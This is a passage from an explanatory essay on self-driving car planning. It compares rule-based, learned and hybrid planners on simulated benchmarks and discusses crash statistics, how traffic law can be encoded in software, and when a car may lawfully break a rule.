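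Hallgarten and colleagues also let a language model choose between staying in the lane, merging left or right, overtaking and waiting, while PDM-Closed planned the path. The best of three language models raised the score to 53. But the language model often switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting, and the car ended up stuck behind the obstacle.

### Two planners in one car

If rule-based and learned planners fail in different scenes, a car could run both and use whichever has the better plan. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines PDM-Closed, which is rule-based, with a version of the learned planner FlowDrive that already includes some rule-based processing of its output. At each time step, both planners propose a path. Mosaic rejects any path that it predicts will cause a collision within two seconds, scores the rest, and follows the better one. If it rejects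 both, the car brakes hard.

On the standard scenes with reactive traffic, Mosaic scored 94.2, FlowDrive 93.0 and PDM-Closed 92.1. By then Gigaflow, a purely learned planner trained only by self-play, had also beaten PDM-Closed with a score of 93.8, so the old gap between rule-based and learned planners in ordinary traffic had closed.

Mosaic gained more in the rare scenes of interPlan. Le Large and colleagues ran PDM-Closed with Mosaic's collision check for this comparison, and the IDM figures come from Hallgarten and colleagues:

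| Scene type | IDM | PDM-Closed | FlowDrive | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Crashed cars | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Overtaking a parked vehicle | 0 | 9 | 27 | 27 |
| Moving over for a parked vehicle | 0 | 74 | 82 | 82 |
| Pedestrian stepping into the road | 66 | 54 | 78 | 86 |
| Lane change, light traffic | 61 | 62 | 68 | 65 |
| Lane change, medium traffic | 61 | 61 | 41 | 62 |
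| Lane change, heavy traffic | 61 | 62 | 39 | 63 |
| All scenes | 31 | 43 | 44 | 54 |

In most rows, Mosaic roughly matches the better of its two planners, as a good selection method should. The exception is crashed cars, where each planner scored zero on its own, but switching between them from moment to moment evidently got the car past some of the wrecks. In construction zones, where neither planner did well, combining them made no difference.

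Mosaic, which combines PDM-Closed and FlowDrive, prevented about as many collisions as either planner did alone with Mosaic's stricter collision check, a short hand-written rule. On the standard scenes, each original planner caused 25 collisions and Mosaic caused 16. With the stricter check, PDM-Closed alone caused 17 and FlowDrive alone caused 15. Running both planners mainly reduced the number of scenes with a score of zero. Mosaic had 17, compared with 28 for PDM-Closed and 23 for FlowDrive with the same check.

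### Giving the rules a lane change

In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) got a higher score in the rare scenes by improving the rules. Their rule-based planner, RAD, builds on PDM-Closed but also generates paths along neighbouring lanes, including oncoming lanes. It searches for a new route at every time step, whereas PDM-Closed searches only once, at the start. It also favours paths that end closer to the destination. If it detects that the way is blocked, it temporarily lowers the penalties for driving against traffic and for leaving the drivable area.

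RAD scored 72 on interPlan, compared with 54 for Mosaic. LAD, a planner based on a small language model, scored 40, and a combination of RAD and LAD scored 74. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many scenes considered hard only require the car to be able to change lanes. They think language models are more useful when the hard part is understanding other people, for example when it is unclear who should go first at a crowded crossing.

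The first conclusion fits the other results well. A planner cannot choose a path it never generates, however good its scoring formula. The low scores of PDM-Closed in 2024 therefore reflected the limits of its 15 candidate paths more than the limits of rule-based planning in general.

But RAD's score is weaker evidence about situations that nobody has foreseen. InterPlan had been public for two years, and RAD's new abilities match those needed in interPlan's scenes: changing lanes, getting round obstacles and leaving a blocked lane. The rules now cover these cases because somebody had seen PDM-Closed fail in them, much as the Waterloo engineers added exceptions after bad test drives. A fairer test would use types of scene that the designers had never seen. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) partly does this with InterPlan-LongTail, a further set of rare and dangerous scenes in which a good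 planner can still avoid a crash. However, this set was built with interPlan's own tools, so it draws on the same stock of situations.

### Does the advantage survive imperfect perception?

All of these tests gave the planner accurate information about its surroundings, and rule-based planners may depend on that more than learned ones do. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* tested this in a simulator that renders realistic camera images. UniAD, a learned driving system from 2023, interpreted the images, and then either its own learned planner or one of 16 textbook planners chose the path without a detailed map.

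Nine of the 16 textbook methods scored higher than UniAD's learned planner, and seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's planner. It did particularly well with stationary cars, hitting them in 13 of 80 scenes, while UniAD's planner hit them in 31. It did no better than UniAD's planner when another car steered straight at it, because its rules relied on UniAD's predictions, which did not include such a move. A newer learned system scored 44.9 on the same scenes, so the result does not show that textbook methods beat the best learned ones.

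The same textbook planner did much worse on nuPlan, where it scored 81.6 on the standard scenes with replayed traffic, while a simpler planner scored 90.0. Planners that search freely for a path tend to cut corners through the oncoming lane, which nuPlan penalises and the other simulator does not.

### What the scores leave out

Each type of rare case has only ten scenes, so one more success can raise the score for that type by ten points and the total by just over one. Mosaic's 30 points for crashed cars are about what it would get for three nearly perfect runs and seven failures. The researchers designed those ten scenes by hand, so they are not a random sample of all accident sites. Even if they were, three successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

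Many situations that have troubled cars in service do not appear in nuPlan or interPlan. NuPlan sorts objects into a handful of classes, such as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle, cone and barrier, so a police officer directing traffic is a pedestrian and a school bus with its stop arm out is a vehicle. A planner could score 100 on both tests without ever having to obey a hand signal. The recordings also exclude night driving and heavy rain. Software inferred the colour of each traffic light from whether cars were moving or waiting, which does not work for a light that has gone dark.

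Fifteen seconds is also too short to measure how long a car stays stuck.

On this evidence, neither type of planner copes well with unusual situations on its own. In 2023, rule-based planners did clearly better than learned ones in ordinary traffic, partly because of how the test worked, but learned planners have since caught up. The best results in rare scenes come from planners that combine both methods or to which an engineer has added the missing manoeuvre. Even these fail about a quarter of the interPlan scenarios or lose about a quarter of the marks.

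### How can a fleet crash rarely and still repeat its mistakes?

Crash rates, unlike simulated scores, show how often cars in service hurt people. Waymo reports that its cars have 88% fewer serious crashes in San Francisco than human drivers.

To check such a figure, outsiders need a complete list of the crashes and a human crash rate for the same streets, hours and weather, because a fleet that stays off difficult roads will look safer than drivers who have to use them. But only a large error would overturn a difference of this size. Even if Waymo had overestimated the human crash rate by a factor of two, its cars would still have 76% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

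A fleet can have a low crash rate and still handle rare situations badly, because nearly all of its driving is ordinary. Suppose that human drivers have the same crash rate everywhere, and call it 1. A self-driving fleet has a rate of 0.1 on ordinary roads, since its cars never get drunk or look at a phone. In unusual situations, which make up one mile in a thousand, its rate is 10. Its overall rate is then

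0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.11.

This fleet has 89% fewer crashes than human drivers overall, but it is ten times as dangerous as they are in unusual situations.

Most literal errors do not end in a crash. Waymo reported no crashes from passing stopped school buses or from the closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, a fleet could make hundreds before the first injury, and its crash rate would not change until then.

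The errors recur because the cars share their software. A wrong priority in the planner can affect every car that meets the same situation until engineers find it and send out an update, which can then correct the whole fleet within days. A fine may stop a human driver from misjudging a school bus again, but it can't correct every other driver as quickly.

Crash rates also leave out harm that does not involve a collision, such as a blocked street or a delayed ambulance, and near misses, such as road workers jumping clear of a car in their closed lane. If two other cars collide while steering around a stalled taxi, the statistics may not link the crash to the taxi. A planner can also avoid crashes and still fail at its task. In interPlan's lane-change scenes, PDM-Closed hit nobody but never reached the lane it needed.

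Crash rates still matter. Serious crashes kill and maim people, while most blocked streets only delay them, so a city might sensibly accept some blocked streets in exchange for far fewer serious crashes. But to weigh the two, it needs to know how long cars obstruct lanes and how often they make a mistake per encounter with a rare situation, rather than per mile. Waymo might even compare well with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally.

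## May a car break a traffic rule when a careful driver would?

If a delivery van blocks a lane beside a solid line, most drivers check that the oncoming lane is empty, cross the line and carry on. That is illegal in many places, but few people would call it careless. A self-driving car can do the same only if its planner allows it. Telling the car to obey the law does not settle whether it should cross, because legislators wrote traffic law for people and left much to their judgment.

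### What the written rules leave out

In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, Prakken (2017) examined how far software could follow Dutch traffic rules. He found them more precise than most law, since drivers have to coordinate quickly without debating first principles. But even a simple rule depended on several others.

One of Prakken's examples is the duty to keep right "as much as possible". He reads it as a duty to keep as far right as is reasonable in the traffic at that moment. If it meant as far right as physically possible, a car would have to run its wheels along the edge of the road. A second rule lifts the duty in a traffic jam on a motorway, so the car has to recognise a jam. A third requires drivers to obey police officers, who may direct them to the left, and a fourth gives the officers' instructions priority over signs and ordinary rules.

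Engineers can encode all of that as explicit exceptions or as a formal ranking of rules. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, which forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic, is harder to encode. According to Prakken, it covers dangerous driving that no specific rule mentions, and it also creates an unstated exception to the specific rules whenever following them would cause danger or obstruction. For example, the duty to keep right does not apply if keeping right would endanger somebody, although the rule itself doesn't say so. Nobody can list every situation in which such an exception might arise.

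Prakken points out that a car does not need the full legal meaning of a vague term, only a policy that keeps it within the law. For example, Dutch drivers may not use full-beam headlights when following another vehicle "at a short distance". A car can comply by dipping its lights early, without an exact definition of a short distance.

This works only when extra caution does no harm. For safety, Google once capped its cars at 25 mph on roads with a limit of 35. Police in California stopped one that was doing 24 mph with a long queue behind it, because state law also forbids driving slowly enough to block normal traffic.

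Sometimes the text of the law does not settle a conflict between two rules. Dutch law has general rules about who goes first, and a separate rule that a driver who is reversing, turning or pulling out must give way to everyone else. The statute did not establish which prevails, so the Dutch Supreme Court had to decide, and in 2002 it ruled that the separate rule does. Before that ruling, an engineer writing a planner would have had to guess which rule to put first.

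### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

A speed limit looks much easier to encode, since a car is either above it or not. Lisa Shay, Gregory Conti and John Nelson of the US Military Academy at West Point and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They asked 52 programmers to write software that would find the speeding offences in a single hour-long commute and issue mock tickets.

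Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were computer science students at West Point and had two weeks for the work. They received speed data from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer and a dataset of the speed limits along the route. One group had to encode the letter of the law and another its intent. A third group worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

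Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability* reports that, for the same drive, the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the speed limit.

A hypothetical drive shows how reasonable programmers can reach such different results. The speed limit is 30 mph, and the sensor takes one reading a second. The car goes 31 mph for 20 seconds, later 33 mph for 10 seconds, and later still 38 mph for 5 seconds.

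| Way of counting | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each reading above the limit | 35 |
| One for each unbroken spell above the limit | 3 |
| One for each spell above 35 mph | 1 |
| One for each spell more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 |

The third method uses a tolerance of 10% of the limit plus 2 mph, which British police generally allow, according to *My Car Broke the Law* in the Michigan Technology Law Review. All four methods measure the speed correctly, but they differ on what counts as one offence and how far over the limit is too far. Police officers normally decide both for themselves.

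The commute also had hills, which pushed the car above the speed limit even when the cruise control was set exactly to it. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own software, all but one said no. The other programmer agreed on the condition that she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

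In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), Hartzog, Conti and colleagues later argued that many laws rest on an implicit assumption that enforcement will be lenient. Software that enforces such a law perfectly makes it stricter than people are used to. Unlike the ticketing software, a self-driving car can avoid most of these questions by cruising at 28 mph, though not when it has to pass the van.

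Adding lawyers to the team may help less than one would hope. In *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024), 15 teams, six of which paired a computer scientist with a law student, turned part of the US bankruptcy code into an advice tool. Most of the tools gave incorrect advice and made the law appear harsher than it is, and the participants did not notice. The participants were students working on a short task in another field of law, so the result is weak evidence about car companies, which have legal departments and years to test.

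### The case for strict compliance

In 2018 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, asked whether self-driving cars should ever exceed the speed limit or drive onto the pavement. It received 178 responses from carmakers, police forces, charities and others. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) analysed the published answers from organisations and found deep disagreement on both questions.

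Some respondents would allow no speeding. Limits reflect reaction times and the force of a crash, which don't change when a car has a good reason to hurry. Any tolerance would soon become the real limit. Police tolerances exist partly because older speedometers were inaccurate and drivers' attention lapses, while an automated driving system can measure its speed continuously. These respondents also rejected the usual example of speeding up to finish overtaking, because a car that needs to speed to get back into its lane should have stayed behind the other vehicle or abandoned the attempt.

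If a car mounts the pavement to let another vehicle past, the people in both vehicles save time, but pedestrians face a danger that the rule was meant to prevent. Several respondents worried about children, elderly people and people who cannot see or hear a car coming.

Exceptions are also hard to get right because the situations that justify them are rare. In an invented example, a car needs to mount the kerb to prevent a crash once every million kilometres, and its software always detects this need. But the software also falsely detects it once every 200,000 kilometres. Over a million kilometres, the car drives onto the pavement six times, five of them by mistake. A narrower exception would reduce the mistakes, but the car would also miss some real emergencies.

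A strict rule is also easier for outsiders to enforce. They can usually tell from a video whether a car crossed a line, but they need the company's records to tell whether it had a good reason.

### The case for lawful exceptions

Reed and colleagues accept that exceptions are difficult, but argue that strictly following the rules will not always be safest. A majority of the organisations would let a car mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority would let it do so slowly to make way for an emergency vehicle. Only about a third would allow it just to keep traffic moving.

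No respondent wanted cars to go much faster than the speed limit. Some would accept going slightly over it for 5 or 10 seconds, for instance to get clear of oncoming traffic. Others mentioned a road where the limit suddenly drops and braking sharply at the sign might surprise the driver behind.

The law already allows human drivers some exceptions. In Britain, driving on a footpath is an offence under the Road Traffic Act 1988 unless the driver can prove that it was necessary to save a life, put out a fire or deal with a similar emergency. In Dutch law, according to Prakken, a driver who carefully passes a red light to get a wounded person to hospital can rely on a general principle that excuses an offence committed to protect a legitimate interest. A self-driving car allowed no exceptions would have to obey stricter rules than human drivers do.

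MTLR describes a case where obeying the speed limit creates danger. A car is merging onto a crowded highway and would have to exceed the limit by 1 mph to reach the only safe gap. If it may never speed, it has to brake hard on the ramp, where the drivers behind expect it to accelerate.

Reed and colleagues also cite a study by Goodall, who found that other vehicles rear-ended automated cars 4.8 times as often as human-driven ones. Goodall suspects that where and when the automated cars stopped at intersections contributed to the difference. The finding supports the argument that a car should behave predictably, but it isn't direct evidence for breaking rules, because a car can stop in a strange place without any rule requiring it.

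A stronger point is that a car sometimes cannot obey every rule. A car behind the van must neither cross the line nor obstruct the road, but it obstructs the road by waiting. Prakken concludes that traffic rules should guide a self-driving car rather than govern it completely. One of his examples is passing a stationary vehicle where the markings forbid it and nothing is coming.

The two sides are partly talking about different manoeuvres. A car that creeps across a solid line with a clear view can stop or go back if it has made a mistake, but one that mounts a kerb at 50 km/h cannot, and it may burst a tyre or hit someone it never detected. The objections about verification and shifted risk are convincing for mounting the kerb and much less so for crossing the line. Passing the van still exposes oncoming drivers to some risk, but a low speed and a long view keep it small.

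Reed and colleagues proposed that governments decide such trade-offs through an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores the possible outcomes so that the car can choose the action with the best score. Legislators would set the values after public consultation, test them in simulation and revise them with experience. The advantage is that elected politicians, rather than a carmaker, would answer for the values. But the formula would be much like a reward function, and researchers have struggled to write reward functions that even rank a crash below staying parked. A minister would have to put a number on how much danger to a pedestrian is acceptable to avoid blocking a road for ten minutes. Reed and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet supplied such a function.

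### What if the maker planned the breach?

A maker may avoid programming a car to break a traffic rule even when it is convinced that breaking the rule is safer. In US law, a person who breaks a safety rule and injures someone as a result may be negligent per se, which means that the breach itself counts as negligence, without separate proof of carelessness. MTLR concludes that the maker of the merging car would probably be negligent per se for letting it exceed the limit by 1 mph.

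If the car brakes on the ramp instead and causes a crash, it has not broken the speed limit, and the injured person has to prove that braking there was unreasonable. The maker therefore has a legal reason to prefer the more dangerous manoeuvre.

This may overstate the problem, because American courts often excuse a breach if obeying the rule would have been more dangerous. But it is uncertain how readily a court would extend that excuse to a breach that an engineer planned months ahead, rather than one a swerving driver chose in a second or two. Reed and colleagues expect seriously injured people to ask to see the algorithms behind the car's choice. A document authorising the car to speed would then be useful evidence against the company.

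Dutch law creates less of this distortion when a car injures a pedestrian or cyclist. Prakken explains that the car's owner is liable in nearly every such case, whether or not the driver broke a rule. Since obeying the letter of the law gives the owner little protection, the best way to avoid paying is to avoid the collision.

MTLR suggests that regulators could solve the American problem by giving self-driving cars a fixed tolerance, like the 10% plus 2 mph that British police use. That would allow 79 mph on a road with a 70 mph limit. Unless the rule also restricted when and for how long a car could use the tolerance, a company could programme its cars to cruise at 79, as the opponents of exceptions feared.

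### A stop that many drivers skip

Tesla learned in 2022 that a regulator will not accept breaking a traffic rule just because people often do it. An experimental version of its Full Self-Driving software could let a car roll through a stop sign at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), as many American drivers do at quiet intersections.

Tesla's recall report to NHTSA lists the conditions under which the car could roll through a stop sign. The intersection had to be an all-way stop, and every road into it had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Visibility had to be sufficient, and the car must not have detected any relevant moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. A driver was supposed to be watching the road. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, but after meetings with NHTSA it agreed to disable the function and recalled 53,822 cars.

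The conditions look like those a sensible driver would apply, but they depended on the car having detected everyone nearby. If the car failed to detect a cyclist, it would treat the intersection as clear and skip the stop that might have given it a second chance to detect the cyclist.

Obeying the rule would also have delayed the Tesla by only a second or two, whereas the car on the ramp breaks the limit to avoid a dangerous manoeuvre. A careful driver may sometimes have a good reason to break a rule, but the fact that other drivers often break it is not one. Their habits can matter indirectly, if the drivers behind expect the car to keep rolling and follow too closely, but the car can reduce that risk by slowing down gradually.

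### What German, British and Californian law allow

Germany has the most explicit procedure. In 2021 its parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to allow cars without a driver in approved areas. Section 1e of the Act sets out what such a car must do if it can continue its journey only by breaking traffic law:

1. It puts itself into a minimal risk condition, which for the car behind the van would normally mean staying stopped.
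2. It proposes possible manoeuvres to a human supervisor, who may be somewhere else, and sends the data needed to assess the situation.
3. The supervisor decides whether to approve a manoeuvre.
4. The car checks any manoeuvre that the supervisor specifies, and refuses to carry it out if it would endanger people.

The car can pass the van only after a person approves the exception. This deals with much of the worry about verification, since a person checks each case and the decision is recorded. The last step adds protection against a supervisor's mistake, but only if the car recognises the danger. Waiting for approval causes delays. These are minor when one lane is blocked, but after a storm hundreds of cars might need approval at the same time, as Waymo's taxis did when the traffic lights failed in San Francisco.

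This procedure does not work when a child runs into the road, because there is no time to ask anyone. The same section separately requires a system for avoiding accidents and reducing harm that gives the highest priority to human life. The section does not list which traffic rules the car may break to do so.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains no such sequence of steps. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing traffic infractions. A car can meet this test even if it will sometimes break a rule, but the test does not identify any breach as permitted. The Act also requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for safer roads overall and for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

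A careful and competent driver would usually pass the van, so this standard leaves more room for judgement than the German procedure. It also leaves the maker less certain, because the maker learns whether its cars' record is acceptable when the regulator assesses them, and may face penalties if it is not. Reed and colleagues wanted legislators to specify the values that a car should apply, but the Act sets a human benchmark and leaves much of the detail to the principles.

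California has allowed a narrow exception for longer. Under its 2018 regulations, a company seeking to operate driverless cars had to certify that the cars would obey traffic law except when they needed to break it to make occupants or other road users safer. That would cover swerving across a line to avoid a child, but probably not going around the van, unless waiting behind it was dangerous.

California's traffic rules were hard to enforce against driverless cars because tickets were for drivers. When police in San Bruno saw an empty Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they could not issue one. Since 1 July 2026, an officer can send the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for an alleged violation, and the company must report it to the DMV. The notice is not itself a fine, unlike the tickets Waymo received over school buses. It mainly lets the DMV see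 a pattern and, if necessary, restrict the company's permit.

For the three ways of handling the van, the difference is mainly in who judges the breach and when:

| Place | Who judges whether the car may pass | When |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | A human supervisor | Before the car moves |
| Britain | The company, under standards that the regulator enforces | In the design, and later from the car's record |
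| California | The company, subject to police notices and the DMV | In the design, and after an alleged violation |

California's system also preserves some of the discretion that the programmers at West Point found so hard to encode. The law allows an officer to issue a notice but does not require it, so an officer who sees a driverless taxi creep around a van on an empty street can choose not to issue one, as they might with a human driver. The company cannot rely on this when it designs the planner, because another officer may decide differently.

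## Can exceptions and priorities be written down in advance?

Even when the law allows a car to cross the solid line to pass the delivery van, engineers have to build a planner that crosses when a careful driver would and otherwise stays behind the line. They can write an exception into the rule about the line, or rank the rules so that more important ones override it. Researchers have formalized both approaches.

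### Scoring a violation

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the rulebook, a method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used to rank outcomes for its cars. Each rule is a formula that scores an outcome, with 0 for full compliance and higher scores for worse violations. The method never rules out an outcome completely, because a car may have only bad options and must still take the least bad one.

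The formula has to guide the car even while it is breaking the rule. Suppose the rule for a 45 km/h limit gives 0 to a car that stays below the limit and 1 to any other. A car that speeds up briefly to escape a danger already scores 1, so it has no reason to slow down again. One alternative from Censi and colleagues multiplies the time above the limit by the largest excess. Two seconds at up to 50 km/h then score 2 × 5 = 10, and a full minute scores 300. They similarly score a collision with a person by the energy transferred to the person's body. A car that cannot avoid hitting someone then still has a reason to brake hard, which Uber's car in Tempe did not have.

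The rulebook then ranks the rules. Path x is at least as good as path y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

A path may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. The ranking of rules can be partial, so engineers may leave two rules unranked against each other.

### Four paths around an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that comes up behind an obstacle in its lane. It has four possible paths, and four rules score them:

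| Path | Blocked? | Crosses the lane boundary? | Too close to the obstacle? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c: cross the line and pass | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d: cross the line and swing wide | No | Yes | No | Longest |

The first rulebook ranks the blockage rule highest and the path length rule lowest. The lane-keeping and clearance rules sit between them and aren't ranked against each other. Path a loses to all the others because it is the only one that stays blocked. Path c beats d because it is shorter and otherwise equal. Paths b and c can't be ranked because one breaks the clearance rule, the other breaks the lane-keeping rule, and neither rule outranks the other, so the planner may take either path.

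Engineers who care which path the car takes can rank the rules. If clearance comes before lane keeping, both c and d beat b, and the car takes c, the shorter of the two. If lane keeping comes first, the car takes b. Censi and colleagues ran both rankings on the planner of a nuTonomy research car, and it planned these two manoeuvres around a stationary vehicle.

Now suppose the obstacle is wider and path b no longer exists. As long as blockage ranks first, the car takes c, however the engineers rank the other two rules. But if they rank lane keeping above blockage, the car takes a, because it is the only path left that stays in the lane. The obstacle does not move, so every new comparison has the same result and the car stays blocked permanently.

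This mistake is easy to miss in testing because, while b is available, the car takes it whether lane keeping ranks just above or just below blockage. The two rankings lead to different behavior only when the gap is too narrow.

A ranking avoids one problem of the weighted cost formula, in which a short planning horizon kept the penalty for waiting too low to justify crossing the line. But it creates another, because no violation of a lower rule, however large, can outweigh the slightest violation of a higher one. In an invented example, a rule requiring 1 m of clearance ranks above lane keeping. One path stays in the lane and leaves 95 cm, while another enters the oncoming lane and leaves the full metre. The planner picks the second path to gain 5 cm. Rulebooks let engineers rank two rules equally and combine them in a weighted sum, which would fix this case but require them to choose weights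 again.

### A rule that yields to its exception

Defeasible logic handles exceptions more directly, because a conclusion holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues used it for the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in a paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2023).

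Queensland's rule 140 forbids a driver to overtake unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. In simplified notation, it becomes

r₁: (always) ⇒ the driver must not overtake

r₂: the view is clear AND overtaking is safe ⇒ the driver may overtake

r₂ > r₁.

The first rule has no conditions, so it always applies. When the car has established both facts in r₂, the two rules contradict each other, and the last line gives r₂ priority. Without that line, no conclusion would follow. If the car cannot confirm that the view is clear, r₂ does not apply and the ban stands.

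Here engineers can add the exception and leave the general rule alone, which the Waterloo rule engine did not allow.

Exceptions written down in advance can still be wrong. Rule 141 forbids overtaking on the left, and Bhuiyan and colleagues wrote down seven exceptions to it. One exception in the law lets a driver pass a stationary vehicle on the left if it is safe to do so. The published code for this exception also requires a marked lane, a condition that belongs to a different exception. A car that followed this code literally would not be allowed to pass a stationary vehicle on the left on a road without marked lanes.

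A faithful translation can also carry over a gap in the original rule. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) examines the principle that drivers give the right of way and never take it. If every driver waits to be given the right of way, traffic stops, so the paper suggests adding that some car must receive it.

Bhuiyan and colleagues tested their translation on 40 overtaking manoeuvres and asked ordinary drivers and experts to judge whether each one was legal. Some were designed to be clearly legal or illegal, and the others were close to a threshold, such as the distance that counts as safe. On average, people agreed with the program on 84% of the clear cases and 59% of the borderline ones.

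The second figure is not much better than the 50% that coin tosses would give, but the researchers had chosen those cases to be hard. The first is more concerning, since about one judgment in six differed where the answer was supposed to be obvious. The test cannot show who was wrong. As Bhuiyan and colleagues point out, only a court can give an authoritative reading of the law in Australia.

### Putting the rules of the road into code

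Researchers have tried to program exceptions for stuck cars for well over a decade. *An Ontology-Based Approach to Relax Traffic Regulation for Autonomous Vehicle Assistance* (Morignot and Nashashibi, 2012) considers a car behind a truck unloading beside a solid line. The paper presents an ontology (a formal description of the things in a field and the relations between them) that covers vehicles, lanes, lines and pavements, and adds rules for when a car may do something illegal.

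Morignot and Nashashibi's car may cross the line if it has stopped behind a stationary vehicle, the lane on the other side is clear, and its "driver emotion" has changed from relaxed to nervous. "Nervous" here means that the car has waited long enough. This lets the rule take account of time already lost, which the cost formula could not do. The researchers did not say how long the wait should be, which they considered a question for psychologists. A second rule lets a nervous car drive onto the pavement when there is no other lane to use. Unlike the first, it does not require the way to be clear, so the rule itself does not protect pedestrians.

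Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) worked on a much larger scale in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, turning the 307 rules of the UK Highway Code into 313 rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. They left out rules that do not concern self-driving cars and split some others into parts. A car sends the program a description of its situation and intentions. The program returns a list of actions, each marked "must" or "should", and the car decides how to use the list.

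They noticed that the Highway Code has an unstated order of priority. A police officer directing traffic overrides a temporary sign, which overrides a permanent sign, which overrides the everyday rules. But they did not encode this order, and their program does not check whether two pieces of its advice conflict. They also warned against following the code to the letter, because it allows a car to drive at night without headlights where there are street lights, which would alarm other drivers.

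*Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) presents the Highway Code's rules for junctions in Logical English, a restricted form of English that people who cannot program can read and a computer can translate into Prolog. Simulated cars and ambulances drove around a network of three roads and two junctions, one with a traffic light and one with stop signs. Before entering a junction, a vehicle could query the rules to find out whether it had permission.

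In the simulation, a monitor standing in for a traffic camera flagged any vehicle that was moving when it should have stopped at a red light. A second program then checked whether the rules permitted that vehicle to do so, excusing an ambulance but treating an ordinary car's violation as punishable. Sartor and colleagues showed that the parts work together and that a person can read the reasons for each decision. They assumed that all sensor readings were correct and reported no accuracy figures. They left it to future work to develop a clear way of writing priorities between rules.

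### Who should choose the ranking?

All these methods require somebody to decide what matters more, and that decision may not be technical. In one of nuTonomy's tests, the planner received false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and were moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) and could not stop in time.

Censi and colleagues first gave a planner a single rule against all collisions. When a vehicle drove toward the car the wrong way in its lane, the planner swerved into the opposite lane and hit another vehicle, because the longer path gave the car more room to brake. They then split the rule in two and made it more important to avoid collisions that would be the car's own fault than those caused by someone else. The planner now stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle. This ranking protects the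 company from blame but leads to an impact at higher speed.

Even the formula used to score a rule can decide which path ranks higher. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) collected 19 driving rules and tried more than one formula for some of them. Suppose one path comes 30 cm too close to another vehicle once, and a second comes 10 cm too close five times. The second path is better if the score is the worst single violation (10 against 30), but the first is better if the score is the sum of all violations (30 against 50).

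Censi and colleagues think engineers should not make the most important of these choices. They regard every priority as open to discussion except human safety, which comes first, and they want national or global regulations to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability after a public debate. Partial rankings make this practical because a regulator could fix a few priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. Censi and colleagues also prove that a manufacturer who ranks only the rules the regulator left unranked cannot reverse any comparison between two paths that the regulator's rulebook already settles.

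Researchers can also check a ranking against human judgment. Chang and colleagues compared theirs with a public dataset of human preferences between driving paths and report that the two agree well. Engineers can adapt this rulebook to different driving contexts, but that requires writing more rankings.

### Does every new city need more exceptions?

Jain and colleagues estimated that moving a rule-based car to a new location can take person-years of retuning. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, argues that the number of edge cases is effectively infinite, because ordinary things can combine in ways that change what a driver should do. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. The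 car should ignore a stop sign printed on a student's T-shirt.

A simple calculation supports Koopman's point. If 20 yes-or-no facts about a scene could each affect the right action, there would be 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, which is too many to write a rule for each.

Defenders of written rules can reply that engineers only need to describe the exceptions, because a general rule covers every other case. The rule totals so far are modest. NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules within a limited area, and Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. In *AUTO-DISCERN*, Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021) listed 35 common-sense driving rules and thought that human drivers do not use many more.

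These numbers are less reassuring than they look. The count of 313 for the Highway Code includes only the exceptions its authors thought of, and a single vague condition such as "safe to overtake" can take a great deal of work to specify. The figure of 200 is an estimate from people whose company relied on the approach.

Rulebooks help somewhat with new places, because a company can keep an international rulebook and add local rules, such as which side of the road to use. Censi and colleagues also prove that adding a rule leaves all earlier comparisons intact, but only if the rule goes at the bottom. A rule about stopping for school buses would be of little use there, because almost any other rule could override it. If engineers put it higher, they have to check again how it interacts with every rule below it.

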